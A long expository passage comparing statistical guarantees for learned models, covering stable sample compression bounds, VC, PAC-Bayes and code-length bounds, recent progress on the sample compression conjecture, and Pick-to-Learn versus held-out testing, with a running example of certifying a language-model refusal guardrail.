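In September 2026 Paccagnan and Tirlea showed that no better bound is possible, with an example in which both of these inequalities hold as equalities.

The data in their example are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The rule sorts them from smallest to largest. For a tiny positive η, it keeps the smallest number if it is at most ε_0 + η, the next if it is at most ε_1 + η, and so on, stopping at the first number that exceeds its threshold. The rule is stable because every number it leaves out is larger than those it keeps, so deleting one of the left-out numbers doesn't affect the earlier comparisons.

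If the rule stops early, after k < N numbers, a new number changes the selection exactly when it is at most ε_k + η. For a uniform draw, the probability of this is ε_k + η, which is just above the bound ε_k. The bound holds only if the rule keeps all N numbers, because the bound is then 100%. As η shrinks to zero, the probability of stopping early approaches δ. In a simulation of a billion datasets with N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the rule kept all ten numbers about 95% of the time, and the probability of change exceeded the bound the rest of the time.

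The same limit applies to the risk. A system that accepts only numbers above ε_k + η fails on a new number with probability exactly ε_k + η, and the selection contains every training number on which the system fails.

No one who assumes only stability can therefore lower the curve at one value of k without raising it at another, because the same construction with the lowered thresholds would violate the new bound with probability above δ. The company can still get a smaller bound by collecting more data, finding a model with fewer decisive requests, or assuming more than stability.

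### What further assumptions could buy

Knowing roughly how many examples the rule will select improves the bound very little. The counting proof gives every row the same share of δ, but Garatti and Campi point out that other divisions are valid, provided someone fixes them in advance. A company that expects about 50 decisive requests could put all of δ on the row m = 6,708. This lowers the bound for k = 50 from 0.79% to 0.75%, the lowest value that any division of δ can reach, but raises the bound for k = 0 from 0.065% to 0.14% and the bound for k = 500 from 5.9% to 6.2%. Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, had already proved a bound of this kind for a single size by elementary means.

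Garatti and Campi use another division to show that the margin above k/N can shrink like 1/√N, the rate for estimating the probability of a fixed event. The older curve's margin shrinks more slowly, by a factor of √(ln N). The gain appears only for very large datasets. At N = 10,000 and k = 50, their division gives a bound of 5.0%, far worse than the ordinary curve. They also prove that for δ below one half, no valid bound that depends only on k, N and δ can be lower than k/N, which is 0.5% for 50 decisive requests out of 10,000.

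Many older results on optimization from data assume *nondegeneracy*, which means roughly that the constraints whose removal would change the solution are enough to determine it. This assumption also seems to improve the bounds only a little, since Berger's bounds don't require it and are very close to the best ones that do.

Stability alone cannot provide a lower limit on the risk. Campi and Garatti need three other assumptions to get one: practically every case that changes the selection is one on which the system fails, cases that leave the selection unchanged one at a time also leave it unchanged together, and each particular case has zero probability of turning up. For N = 10,000, k = 50 and δ = 0.01, the risk would then lie between 0.28% and 0.81%. They tested the method on convex shapes drawn around 1,000 random points in three dimensions, where all three assumptions hold. The risks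 in repeated trials spread over most of the range between the two limits, so the bounds are close to the actual spread of risks in at least one natural problem.

Support vector machines for classification do not meet the first of these assumptions. A new example that falls inside the band on the correct side changes the selection even though the machine labels it correctly, so the true risk may be well below the bound. The company's data would not meet the third, because users often send identical requests. Its 0.79% upper bound would still hold, but the company could not tell from the selection how far below that figure the risk might be.

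## What VC and PAC-Bayes bounds count instead

The compression bounds depend on how many examples it takes to rebuild the learned system. The two best-known families of bounds in learning theory use other quantities. VC bounds, which go back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971, depend on the variety of rules the learner could have produced. PAC-Bayes bounds date from the late 1990s and depend on how far training moved the model from a guess made beforehand. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the risk is low.) All of these bounds correct for the bias that comes from choosing a model on its training data, so we can compare the size of their corrections.

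### Counting every rule the learner could produce

The learner that draws rectangles has infinitely many to choose from, so a union bound over all of them would be useless. But on any finite dataset, most rectangles give the same labels as some other rectangle. The *VC dimension* measures how varied the remaining labellings can be. It is the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way.

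The VC dimension of upright rectangles is 4. If four points are placed like the north, east, south and west marks on a compass, then for each of the 16 ways to label them, some rectangle contains exactly the positive points. No five points allow this. At most four of the five are needed to include a leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest point, and any rectangle that contains those also contains the rest. So no rectangle can label a remaining point negative and the others positive.

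A small VC dimension keeps down the number of labellings on larger datasets too. The Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma limits a class of VC dimension d to at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (n + 1)^d

different labellings of n points. For rectangles and 10,000 points, that is about 4 × 10^14, a tiny share of the 2^10,000 conceivable labellings. It is also almost exactly the number of ways to choose four points out of 10,000, which is what the compression bound has to cover.

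Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, state the standard bound for rules without training errors. With confidence 1 − δ, every rule in the class that labels all N examples correctly has a risk of at most ε, provided that

2 · (2N + 1)^d · (1 − ε/4)^N < δ.

The proof uses a trick called double sampling. A union bound needs a finite list, but there is no finite list of the cases that might turn up in future. We therefore imagine a second sample of N fresh cases and consider only how the rules label these 2N cases. If a rule has a high risk but made no errors on the first sample, all its errors fall in the second. A random shuffle of the 2N cases is very unlikely to split the errors this way. The factor (2N + 1)^d counts the labellings for which this has to hold.

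This extra step makes the VC bound looser. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound for rectangles is 1.8%, compared with 0.42% from the general compression bound and 0.15% from the stable one. The VC bound rises to 4.2% for d = 10 and 38% for d = 100, and is vacuous from d = 290 onwards.

The company's model is far beyond that point, because even the smallest standard adapter mentioned earlier, with roughly 700,000 parameters, can store the labels of far more than 290 requests. If we assume for illustration that its VC dimension equals its number of parameters, the formula gives a risk bound of 400%, and the company would need about 6.5 billion labelled requests to bring it down to 1%. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet and colleagues describe VC bounds for deep networks as either vacuous or impossible to compute.

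A better proof would not make the approach work, as the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. The Inception network fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly, but it then failed on about 14% of new pictures when trained on the true labels and 90% when trained on the random ones. A bound that depends only on the class of rules, the number of examples and the training errors has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 90% even for the true labels. A compression bound can differ between the two cases. A network that has memorised random labels cannot be rebuilt from a few of its examples, so k would be large.

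### Charging for the distance from a guess

PAC-Bayes bounds let the company favour some models over others, as long as it does so before it sees the data. It chooses a probability distribution, the *prior* P, over all the models that training could produce. After training, it reports a second distribution, the *posterior* Q, which puts most of its weight on models that did well. Despite its name, the posterior can come from any training method and need not follow Bayes' rule.

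The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to the posterior:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q.

Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,024 models. If the posterior puts all its weight on one model, the KL divergence is ln 1,024, or about 6.9. If it spreads its weight evenly over the better half, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7. A less specific choice is less likely to fit the data by luck, so the bound adds a smaller penalty.

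David McAllester proved the best-known bound of this type, and Andreas Maurer later tightened it. In the version that Bazinet and colleagues give, with confidence 1 − δ and for every posterior at once,

average risk ≤ average training error + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N ),

where both averages are over models drawn from Q. With N = 10,000, δ = 0.01, a divergence of 50 and no training errors, this gives 5.5%. The square root makes the formula loose when errors are rare. A sharper form uses the quantity kl(q, p) from the compression bound for scores:

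kl(average training error, average risk) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N.

In the same example, it gives 0.60%.

For a neural network, the prior is often a bell curve around each parameter's starting value, and the posterior is a bell curve around its trained value. If both curves have the same width s, a parameter that moves by x widths adds x²/2 to the divergence. A million parameters that each move by a hundredth of a width add 50 in total, the same as one parameter that moves by ten widths. A large network can therefore get a useful bound if its parameters move little relative to the width. The company can't simply make the curves very wide, because the extra noise in the parameters would cause models drawn from the posterior to make more errors.

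The PAC-Bayes guarantee bounds the average risk of models drawn at random from the posterior. To match it exactly, the company would have to draw new parameters for every request. If it deploys a single draw instead, an average risk of 0.60% still allows up to one draw in ten to have a risk of 6%. The average training error has no simple formula for a large network, so computing the bound means estimating that error from a sample of models and allowing for the uncertainty in the estimate.

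### A single model with a short code

PAC-Bayes can also certify one fixed model. If the posterior puts all its weight on a model h, the KL divergence in the bound is ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the weight the prior gave to h.

Codes provide a natural prior. Suppose the company chooses, before it sees the data, a way to write every possible model as a string of bits, and no model's string is the beginning of another's. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the weights 2^(−b), where b is the length of a model's string, add up to at most 1. A model with a b-bit code costs

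ln(2^b) = b · ln 2 ≈ 0.69b.

When the model makes no training errors, the bound follows from the same union bound as for compression. Each model gets a share δ · 2^(−b) of the allowed failure probability, and

risk ≤ 1 − exp(−[b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / N).

The 80-bit adapter of Lamb and colleagues shows how short a code can be. The guardrail has 32 layers, and the adapter has one trained number per layer. Storing these numbers at two bits each takes 64 bits, and a scale shared by all of them takes another 16. A separate scale for each layer would have made the code 576 bits long. If an 80-bit adapter made no errors on 10,000 requests, the formula would give an error bound of 0.60%.

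In practice, the length of the code varies with the result of training, so the code must also record its own length. With Lamb and colleagues' coding, this raises the total from 80 bits to 91 and the bound to 0.67%. Everything else needed to turn the bits into a working model must be independent of the data: the frozen model, the random directions in which the adapter can change it, and the decoding program. Choosing among K configurations adds about log₂ K bits, as it would to a message.

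### The prices in one currency

In the general compression bound, ln C(N, k) takes the place of the KL divergence. Both are natural logarithms, and their unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. This makes it possible to compare a code with a set of retained examples. For N = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and no errors on the data:

| Description of the learned system | Price in nats | Bound on the risk |
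|---|---|---|
| 80-bit adapter, length known beforehand | 55.5 | 0.60% |
| 7 retained examples | 55.9 | 0.65% |
| 80-bit adapter, length included in the code | 63.1 | 0.67% |
| 50 retained examples | 311.9 | 3.2% |
| Standard adapter of 0.8 million bits | about 550,000 | 100% |

An 80-bit adapter loosens the bound about as much as seven retained examples, or eight if the code includes its own length. The company's 50 decisive requests loosen it as much as a 450-bit code. If their selection is stable, the bound falls to 0.79%, the same as for a code of about 110 bits. Stability thus reduces the equivalent code length per example from about nine bits to about two.

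The complexity terms also depend differently on the size of the dataset. An 80-bit code contributes 55 nats however large the dataset is. The term for picking out seven examples grows with the number of examples to pick from, and reaches 88 nats at a million. The bound still falls as the dataset grows, because the company divides the term by a much larger N.

The bounds also differ in what the company has to decide beforehand:

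| Bound | Depends on | Fixed before seeing the data | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC | VC dimension | Class of possible rules | Any single model in the class |
| PAC-Bayes | KL divergence | Prior | A random draw from the posterior |
| Code length | Bits in the model's code | Code and decoder | One model |
| General compression | Retained examples and message | Rebuilding rule and message weights | One model |
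| Stable compression | Decisive examples | Selection and rebuilding rules | One model |

All of them also depend on N and δ, and all assume i.i.d. data.

The most important practical difference is in the third column. With a prior or a code, the company has to guess which models will turn out well, and a poor guess loosens the bounds on good models. A compression scheme doesn't require this guess, because the company only divides δ among positions in the dataset, and the examples in those positions determine the models. A prior centred on a capable pretrained model may still be an excellent guess for a small change in behaviour, which is why short adapters can get useful bounds.

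VC bounds apply to a network trained in any way, but they are vacuous for the networks people use. According to *Bound to Disagree*, three frameworks can give useful bounds using only the training set. Each restricts the model in a different way, requiring it to be random, to have a short code, or to come from a few training examples.

### A comparison on handwritten digits

The penalties above show how much a description of a given size loosens a bound, but not how small a description training can find. In *Sample Compression Unleashed*, Bazinet and colleagues tried both approaches on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. They trained small image networks with Pick-to-Learn, which retains the examples that the network handles worst, here 32 at a time. They compared this with a method by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues that trains a random network to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound.

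Their main measure was the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. The bound on the average loss was 0.011 with PAC-Bayes training and 0.83 with compression. Bazinet and colleagues attribute the gap to what each method optimises. PAC-Bayes training reduces the training error and the KL divergence together. Pick-to-Learn always adds the examples with the highest loss, whether or not the reduction in errors outweighs the increase in ln C(N, k), which grows quickly with each addition in a large dataset.

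The gap is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because they seem to be on different scales. Bazinet and colleagues capped the loss at 11.5, but the PAC-Bayes theorem they use requires a loss between 0 and 1, so the loss must have been divided by 11.5 or rescaled in a similar way. The test results fit this explanation. The PAC-Bayes network had a test loss of 0.0045, about a tenth of the 0.0499 for a network trained in the standard way, although the two misclassified about the same share of test images. Multiplying the PAC-Bayes bound by 11.5 gives 0.13, and the compression bound is about six times that, instead of 74 times the original figure.

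Error rates avoid the problem of scale. The PAC-Bayes bound was 1.94% for a network that misclassified 1.05% of the test images, and the compression bound was 7.11% for one that misclassified 1.14%. But the ranking depends on which compression bound is used, and the 7.11% comes from the general bound for scores. The second network made no training errors and retained about 1.2% of its examples, so the bound for a stable selection would be below 2%, about the same as the PAC-Bayes bound.

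PAC-Bayes training also needs more computation because it learns a mean and a width for every parameter, which doubles the number of trained values. Bazinet and colleagues evaluated the PAC-Bayes bound by running 5,000 randomly drawn networks over the data, whereas the compression bound needs a single pass.

### From VC dimension to compression

Upright rectangles have VC dimension 4 and can be rebuilt from four examples. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2 and can be rebuilt from the two outermost positive points. Littlestone and Warmuth asked in 1986 whether every learnable class can be compressed in this way, with the number of retained examples depending only on the VC dimension d and not on the size of the dataset. They had proved the converse, that a class of rules is learnable if it has a compression scheme of fixed size.

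Floyd and Warmuth made the question more precise in 1995 with their *sample compression conjecture* that O(d) examples, meaning at most some constant times d, are enough. No scheme could do much better for every class. For example, one class consists of the rules that mark at most d whole numbers as positive and all others as negative. Any scheme for this class has to retain at least d examples, however long a message it adds. According to Cai and colleagues, nobody has found a class of yes-or-no rules that needs more than d labelled examples.

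Floyd and Warmuth proved the conjecture for *maximum classes*, whose size equals the upper bound in the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma. They suggested handling other classes by adding rules until they become maximum. In 2024 Chase and colleagues showed that this fails for some classes, because the enlarged class must have a VC dimension exponential in d.

Early schemes that worked for any class used boosting, which combines many mediocre rules into an accurate vote. They kept on the order of d · log N examples, so they grew with the dataset. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) removed the dependence on N. Its proof starts from the fact that, for any weighting of the training examples, some rule learned from only O(d) of them correctly labels at least two thirds of the examples by weight. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games,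 then implies that a rule drawn from one fixed distribution over such rules labels each training example correctly with probability at least two thirds.

A majority vote over a long enough list of drawn rules then labels the whole dataset correctly. The scheme keeps the O(d) examples behind each rule, along with a message that sorts them into groups. The required length of the list depends on the *dual VC dimension*, which we get by swapping the roles of rules and points. This can be far larger than d but is always less than 2^(d+1), so for d = 10 it could be as high as 2,047. The scheme's size is therefore exponential in d in the worst case.

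This remained the best general result for about ten years. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues published a proof that O(d² log² d) examples and a message of O(d log² d) bits are enough. Cogentic, a system of cooperating AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, had found the proof autonomously. It was asked to resolve the conjecture or, failing that, to find a polynomial or at least a subexponential bound, with no hints about the method. Its first scheme had a size that grew roughly like d¹⁶, which it improved to d⁶, then d³, and finally the published result. The run cost about $344. The human authors simplified the proof and related it to earlier work.

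### How the new scheme works

The scheme also ends in a weighted vote, but it avoids the dual VC dimension by describing the voters in a cheaper way. Before anyone sees the data, the selection rule and the rebuilding rule agree on an order for all the rules in the class. (The proof may assume that the class is finite, thanks to an older theorem.)

Most of the retained examples only pick the voters, and their labels don't matter. These points divide the class into cells. Two rules are in the same cell if they label every point the same way. The rebuilding rule takes the first rule in each cell, using the agreed order. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, n points produce at most (n + 1)^d cells, so a fairly small set of points identifies a large pool of voters without any message.

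The remaining retained examples have labels and set the weights of the votes. Suppose the voters in the pool can be weighted so that at most a quarter of the weight is wrong on every training example. The selection rule starts with equal weights. In each round, it retains the training example on which the most weight is wrong and lowers the weight of every voter that mislabelled it. After O(d log d) rounds, the average of the weights used so far gives the correct label a majority on every training example. The rebuilding rule computes the same weights by going through the retained examples in the order the message supplies, so no weighting has to be transmitted.

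The hard part is choosing the points so that the pool contains good enough voters. At the start there are no points and only one cell, and the first rule in the order may be very inaccurate. The proof begins with all the weight on a rule that fits the data. Each round shifts weight towards earlier rules in the same cell, while allowing only a small additional error on each training example. A two-player game determines the shift. Each player proposes a distribution over the rules, a rule is drawn at random from each distribution, and the player whose rule comes earlier in the order wins.

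At the equilibrium of this game, only the limits on the errors can stop more weight from moving forward. Rules that are far apart in the order tend to disagree on the training examples where those limits bind, so adding such examples to the set of points splits the cells. If enough of the cells each have a single rule that holds most of their weight, one last batch of points makes those rules first in their new cells. The pool then holds at least a quarter of the total weight, which is enough for the vote, and the search ends.

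Otherwise, adding O(d log d) new points spreads the weight over more cells and raises its entropy, a measure of this spread, by more than 1/128 of a bit. The entropy cannot exceed d · log₂(n + 1) for n points, so this can happen in only O(d log d) rounds. Each round adds O(d log d) points, so the total is O(d² log² d).

The unlabelled points account for nearly all of the size, since the scheme needs only O(d log d) labelled examples. Cai and colleagues hope their ideas can lead to a scheme of size O(d), which would prove the original conjecture. The conjecture was still open when they published. It cannot extend from two labels to infinitely many, because Pabbaraju has constructed a learnable class with infinitely many labels that has no scheme of fixed size.

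### Why the theorem does not produce certificates

The company cannot turn this result into a certificate for its assistant, because the theorem limits the size of the selection but not the time needed to find it. The construction needs an ordered list of all the rules in the class and an equilibrium of a game played over that list. An adapter with 700,000 parameters of 16 bits each has 2^11,200,000 possible settings, which is too many to list.

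The constants are also very large. The proof gives explicit values for most of them, and for the rectangle, where d = 4, its limit on the number of retained points is above 77 billion, although four points are enough. Cai and colleagues were studying how the size grows with d and had no reason to keep the constants small, but with 10,000 examples a limit this large is no better than retaining all of them.

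Even if the company could find a small selection this way, the certificate would apply to the rule rebuilt from that selection, not to the trained model. The rebuilt rule is a weighted vote of up to (k + 1)^d rules from the class, and it may disagree with the trained model on new requests, so the company would have to deploy the vote to rely on the certificate.

A proof of the original conjecture would not change much for large networks. It would provide a scheme of size proportional to d for every dataset that the class can label, including randomly labelled ones. When d is larger than the number of training examples, keeping the whole training set already meets that limit. The company needs a small selection for the data it actually has to get a useful certificate, and such a selection can exist even when the VC dimension is infinite. For example, flat surfaces in a space with infinitely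 many measurements have infinite VC dimension, but the perceptron keeps at most 100 examples there if the classes are separated by a margin of 0.1.

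## Pick-to-Learn and the comparison with a held-out test set

Ordinary fine-tuning does not produce a small set of decisive requests. *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm* (Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti, 2023) introduces a method, P2L, that does. P2L puts a loop around an existing training method and feeds it a few examples, chosen one at a time. The selection is stable for any training method, so the bound for stable selections applies. The company could instead set aside some requests and test the model on them. That is simpler, so P2L is useful only if it offers something that a held-out test set doesn't.

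### The loop

The company supplies a training method, a starting model and a ranking of examples by how badly a given model handles them. Every example that the model fails must rank above every example that it passes. For a classifier, the ranking can use the probability that the model gives to the correct label, with anything below 50% counted as a failure. P2L then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current model on all the examples not yet picked.
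2. If it passes every one, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the worst-handled example to the training set.
4. Retrain on the training set and go back to step 1.

Suppose seven requests have harm scores of 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The correct response is "answer" for the first four and "refuse" for the last three. The model answers every request that scores below a single cut-off and refuses the rest. The training method puts the cut-off halfway between the highest "answer" score and the lowest "refuse" score in the training set. If the set has no "answer" requests, the method uses 0 as the highest "answer" score, and if it has no "refuse" requests, the method uses 10 as the lowest "refuse" score.

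With a starting cut-off of 3, the model wrongly refuses the requests at 4 and 5. The one at 5 is further on the wrong side, so P2L picks it, and retraining moves the cut-off to 7.5. The model now wrongly answers the request at 7. P2L picks that one too, and retraining moves the cut-off to 6. The model then handles the other five requests correctly, so two of the seven examples are decisive.

The final model doesn't have to pass the examples that P2L picked, because the loop checks only the others. The bound already counts every picked example against the model.

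### Why the selection is stable

Suppose P2L picks 50 of the 10,000 requests. The company then deletes one that P2L did not pick and runs the loop again. The starting model is the same, and the deleted request was not the one it handled worst, so the first pick is the same. Training on that pick gives the same model as before, so the second pick is also the same, and so on. After 50 rounds, the model passes all the remaining requests, as it did before, and the loop stops. The same argument applies if the company deletes more of the unpicked requests.

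This works for any training method that always produces the same model from the same examples in the same order. The company therefore has to fix the random seeds in advance and break ties by the content of the requests, not their position in the dataset.

Running P2L on the 50 picked requests alone rebuilds the model. The loop picks them in the original order, so the bound doesn't have to account for a message that records the order.

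The sharper bound in *Compression, Generalization and Learning* also requires that every failure would have changed the selection. P2L meets this requirement, because if the loop runs on the 50 picks plus a new request that the final model fails, it always picks the new request. It either does so along the way or first makes the same 50 picks and arrives at the same model. In the second case, that model fails the new request, so the loop can't stop and picks it next. The bound therefore applies with k equal to the number of picks. Paccagnan and colleagues also prove that the bound holds when the data contain identical examples, provided each copy counts separately.

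The converse is false, because a new request might be the worst-handled one in an early round and change the selection even though the final model handles it well. According to Paccagnan and colleagues, this is the only source of looseness in the P2L bound.

### Starting models and shortcuts

A good starting model reduces the number of picks. The company would start from its pretrained language model, which does not increase the bound. It could also use some of the requests to improve the starting model, but those requests would no longer count towards N. If it used 2,000 of them this way, the bound would improve only if k fell from 50 to 37 or fewer.

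After each pick, the company can continue training from the previous model instead of retraining from scratch, which is known as a *warm start*. The resulting model depends only on the starting model and the ordered list of picks, so the proof still holds. A warm start needs fewer training steps, and the model changes less with each new example, which helps the loop finish.

P2L can also add several examples at a time, such as the 32 that the model handles worst. This is equivalent to picking them one by one and retraining after every 32nd pick, so the guarantee is unchanged. Adding examples in batches saves time but can make k larger, because the 32 worst may include near-duplicates where one would have been enough. When fewer than 32 failures are left, the loop adds them to the selection and stops without retraining.

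### Stopping early

The basic loop runs until no failures remain, which is a problem when some labels are wrong. If someone has marked a harmless request "refuse", a good model will fail on that example, and P2L will pick it and train the model on the wrong label.

In *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, Paccagnan and colleagues introduce a variant, P2L+, that can stop earlier. Any remaining failures count towards k, so 40 picks and six failures give a bound of 0.74%. A mislabelled request still adds one to k, but the model no longer has to learn from it.

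Stopping after a number of picks fixed in advance requires no correction. The company can also save the model after every pick and choose one afterwards, if it divides δ by N to cover every possible stopping point. For k = 50, this raises the bound from 0.79% to 1.0%. In *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning*, Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues (2025) choose the stopping point similarly when training a network on a series of tasks. They go back to the round with the lowest bound, but use the general compression bound, which needs no such correction.

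P2L+ also lets the company rank and pick examples by one measure, such as the ordinary training loss, and certify a different property, such as whether the model refuses correctly. It can certify several properties of the same model if it divides δ among them.

### Digits and product reviews

In *Sample Compression Unleashed*, Bazinet and colleagues used P2L to train small networks on five pairs of handwritten digits. The networks started with random parameters, and the loop ran until they made no errors on the unpicked images. Across two network designs, P2L retained between 0.7% and 3.4% of the data. The table shows averages over five runs for the convolutional network, a type designed for images. The comparison network trained on all the data in the usual way.

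| Digits | Share retained | Test error, P2L | Test error, all data | Bound at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 0.87% | 0.25% | 0.22% | 1.2% |
| 1 and 7 | 0.72% | 0.38% | 0.17% | 1.0% |
| 2 and 3 | 1.61% | 0.27% | 0.16% | 2.1% |
| 4 and 9 | 2.23% | 0.77% | 0.44% | 2.8% |
| 5 and 6 | 1.15% | 0.47% | 0.30% | 1.6% |

The bounds in the last column come from applying the formula for stable selections to the average number of retained images. Bazinet and colleagues published lower values, from 0.86% to 2.53%. In *Bound to Disagree*, they thank Paccagnan for pointing out an error in their code for the P2L bound. That error may explain the difference.

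A network can impressively tell ones from sevens after training on only about 84 images. Bazinet and colleagues describe the increase in test error as slight. It is at most a third of a percentage point, but for ones and sevens the error more than doubled.

They also tried stopping the loop early, at the round with the lowest general bound. For fours and nines, the network then retained 1.26% of the images and failed on 0.51% of the training images. Under the P2L+ theorem, this gives a bound of about 2.6%, including the correction for choosing the stopping point, compared with 2.8% for the full run. But stopping early raised the test error from 0.77% to 1.13%.

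The largest test used DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. Bazinet and colleagues trained a starting model on half of the training data and ran P2L on the other half, about 144,000 reviews, adding 32 at a time. They stopped when the loss on separate validation data no longer improved. By then P2L had retained about 1,138 reviews, or 0.79%. The test error was 5.60%, compared with 4.19% for ordinary training, and the bound was 13.91%.

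The 13.91% comes from the general bound for scores, because the original P2L bound doesn't allow for remaining failures and the model still made errors on 4.73% of the training data. The P2L+ theorem, which came out later in 2025, does allow for them. With 1,138 picks and roughly 6,760 failures, k is about 7,900, and the theorem gives a bound of 5.9% even after dividing δ by 144,000 to cover every stopping point. Most of the gap between 13.91% and the test error therefore came from the older bound, not from P2L's choice of reviews.

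### The case for the held-out test

In *Pick-to-Learn and Self-Certified Gaussian Process Approximations*, Marks and Paccagnan call the held-out approach "the gold standard", although Paccagnan co-invented P2L. They also point out that many bounds computed from training data are no better than held-out bounds.

If the company trains on 9,000 requests and the model passes the other 1,000, the bound is 0.46%. If it uses P2L on all 10,000 and 50 are decisive, the bound is 0.79%. P2L would need 24 or fewer decisive requests to give a lower bound than a held-out test with no failures. With 50 decisive requests, it would give a lower bound than a held-out test with two failures, whose bound is 0.84%.

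P2L is at a disadvantage because its bound can't be lower than k/N, however well the final model performs. In the digit experiments, k/N was between about two and six times the test error. With a held-out test set, only actual failures and the limited size of the test raise the bound.

For a rough comparison with the digit results, suppose Bazinet and colleagues had held out a fifth of the images of zeros and eights, and the network had made errors on 0.22% of them, as the ordinary network did on test images. Those five errors among 2,119 images would have given a bound of 0.6% instead of 1.2%. For fours and nines, the same calculation gives 0.9% instead of 2.8%. A network trained on four fifths of the data would probably do slightly worse than this assumes, but the differences between the bounds are large enough to allow for that. For the product reviews, an error rate of 4.19% on 10,000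 held-out reviews would give a bound of 4.7%.

P2L doesn't reduce the amount of labelling either, because the loop needs a label for every unpicked example to rank them by how badly the model handles them. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) uses a calibrated approximation to this ranking to adapt the method to active learning, in which the learner chooses which points to label.

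### Certifying one model through another

Both P2L and the held-out test seem to restrict how the company trains the model it wants to release, either by constraining the training method or by reducing the labelled data available for training. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet and colleagues avoid these restrictions by certifying a second model, the *surrogate*, and measuring how often the two models give different answers.

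Whenever the target model is wrong and the surrogate is right, their answers must differ. So

risk of the target ≤ risk of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

Any valid certificate can bound the surrogate's risk. To bound the disagreement, the company runs both models on new cases, counts the differences and applies the Clopper–Pearson limit. This count needs no labels, because it doesn't matter which model is right. Suppose the surrogate's risk bound is 0.79% and the models disagree on 30 of 10,000 unlabelled requests. The bound on the disagreement is 0.45%, so the target's risk is at most about 1.2%. The confidence is 98%, because each bound has a 1% chance of being false.

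Bazinet and colleagues tried this with a small network on the MNIST digits and a larger one on the CIFAR10 pictures. They kept a fifth of the training data, after removing a validation set, to measure the disagreement. The target networks had test errors of 0.50% and 5.84%. Their bounds depended heavily on the kind of surrogate:

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
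| Pick-to-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Short code (model compression) | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Best of the other ways to select examples | 21.50% | 81.72% |

The random subset did best on both datasets, so the best way to certify a surrogate was, in effect, a held-out test. Because the choice of subset didn't depend on the data, the rest of the labelled data could be used to test the surrogate with no correction for the choice. P2L had to balance accuracy against the number of picks, which seems to have been much harder on CIFAR10.

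Testing the target networks directly would have given even tighter bounds. The images that Bazinet and colleagues set aside for measuring disagreement had labels, and there were about 10,800 for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR10. At the error rates above, a test on these images would have given bounds of about 0.7% and 6.4%. The surrogate method is useful when new cases are plentiful and labels are expensive, as may be true for a company with heavy traffic and few reviewers. But the bound also includes the surrogate's own risk, so Bazinet and colleagues warn that it can be hard to find a good surrogate for a very complex model.

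### When withholding data is expensive

The inventors of P2L mainly reply that a held-out test withholds data from training, whereas P2L uses the same examples to train the model and to certify it. Paccagnan and colleagues have worked on problems where this matters, including predicting whether a patient in cardiac arrest would respond to a defibrillator shock, where the records exist but are hard to obtain. They have also worked on testing spacesuits by bombarding them with particles, where a single data point can be costly.

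They compared the approaches on a small digit problem, in which a network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 after seeing only 1,000 images. They repeated this on 60 separate sets of 1,000 images and tried different ways of dividing each set. The table gives the averages for the division with the lowest bound, at δ = 0.035:

| Method | Bound | Test error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 14.3% | 7.2% | 2 min 1 s |
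| Held-out test | 12.9% | 7.9% | 5 s |
| PAC-Bayes | 17.7% | 8.8% | 4 min 1 s |

P2L produced a better network than the held-out approach, but a weaker certificate. Its network was as accurate as one trained on all 1,000 images, for which no held-out bound is available, but the gain was less than a percentage point. To get the 14.3%, P2L also had to use half of the images to train the starting model, and those images did not count toward N.

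In a second experiment, a tiny network learned a curve from 200 noisy points, and a prediction failed if it was off by more than 0.1. P2L had a bound of 17.2% and an actual risk of 6.4%, compared with 25.0% and 17.3% for the held-out approach. These results favour P2L, but the training settings differed. P2L used a learning rate of 0.1, while the highest rate tried with the held-out approach was 0.01. Given the noise, even a perfect curve would fail on 4.6% of new points, so the held-out network was far from the best possible. The gap remained even when nearly all the data went into training, so withholding data can't be the main cause. Paccagnan and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because ordinary training doesn't aim directly at errors below 0.1.

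The best evidence for the reply comes from *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*. It concerns the Duffing oscillator, a standard model of a driven vibration in which the acceleration is

x − x³ − 0.05v + 0.4 cos(1.3t),

where x is the position, v the velocity and t the time. The starting state is random. The task is to draw a region, called a *reachable set*, that will contain the position and velocity at time 100 with high probability. A smaller region is more useful, since an engineer has to keep everything in it safe.

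Paccagnan and colleagues gave each method 2,000 simulated end states and the same algorithm for drawing regions. The algorithm gives low scores to points where the training data is dense, and its region includes every point that scores no higher than the highest-scoring training point. P2L used 200 points for its starting region and ran on the other 1,800. Its bound on the probability that an end state falls outside the region averaged 3.4%, which corresponds to about 37 decisive points.

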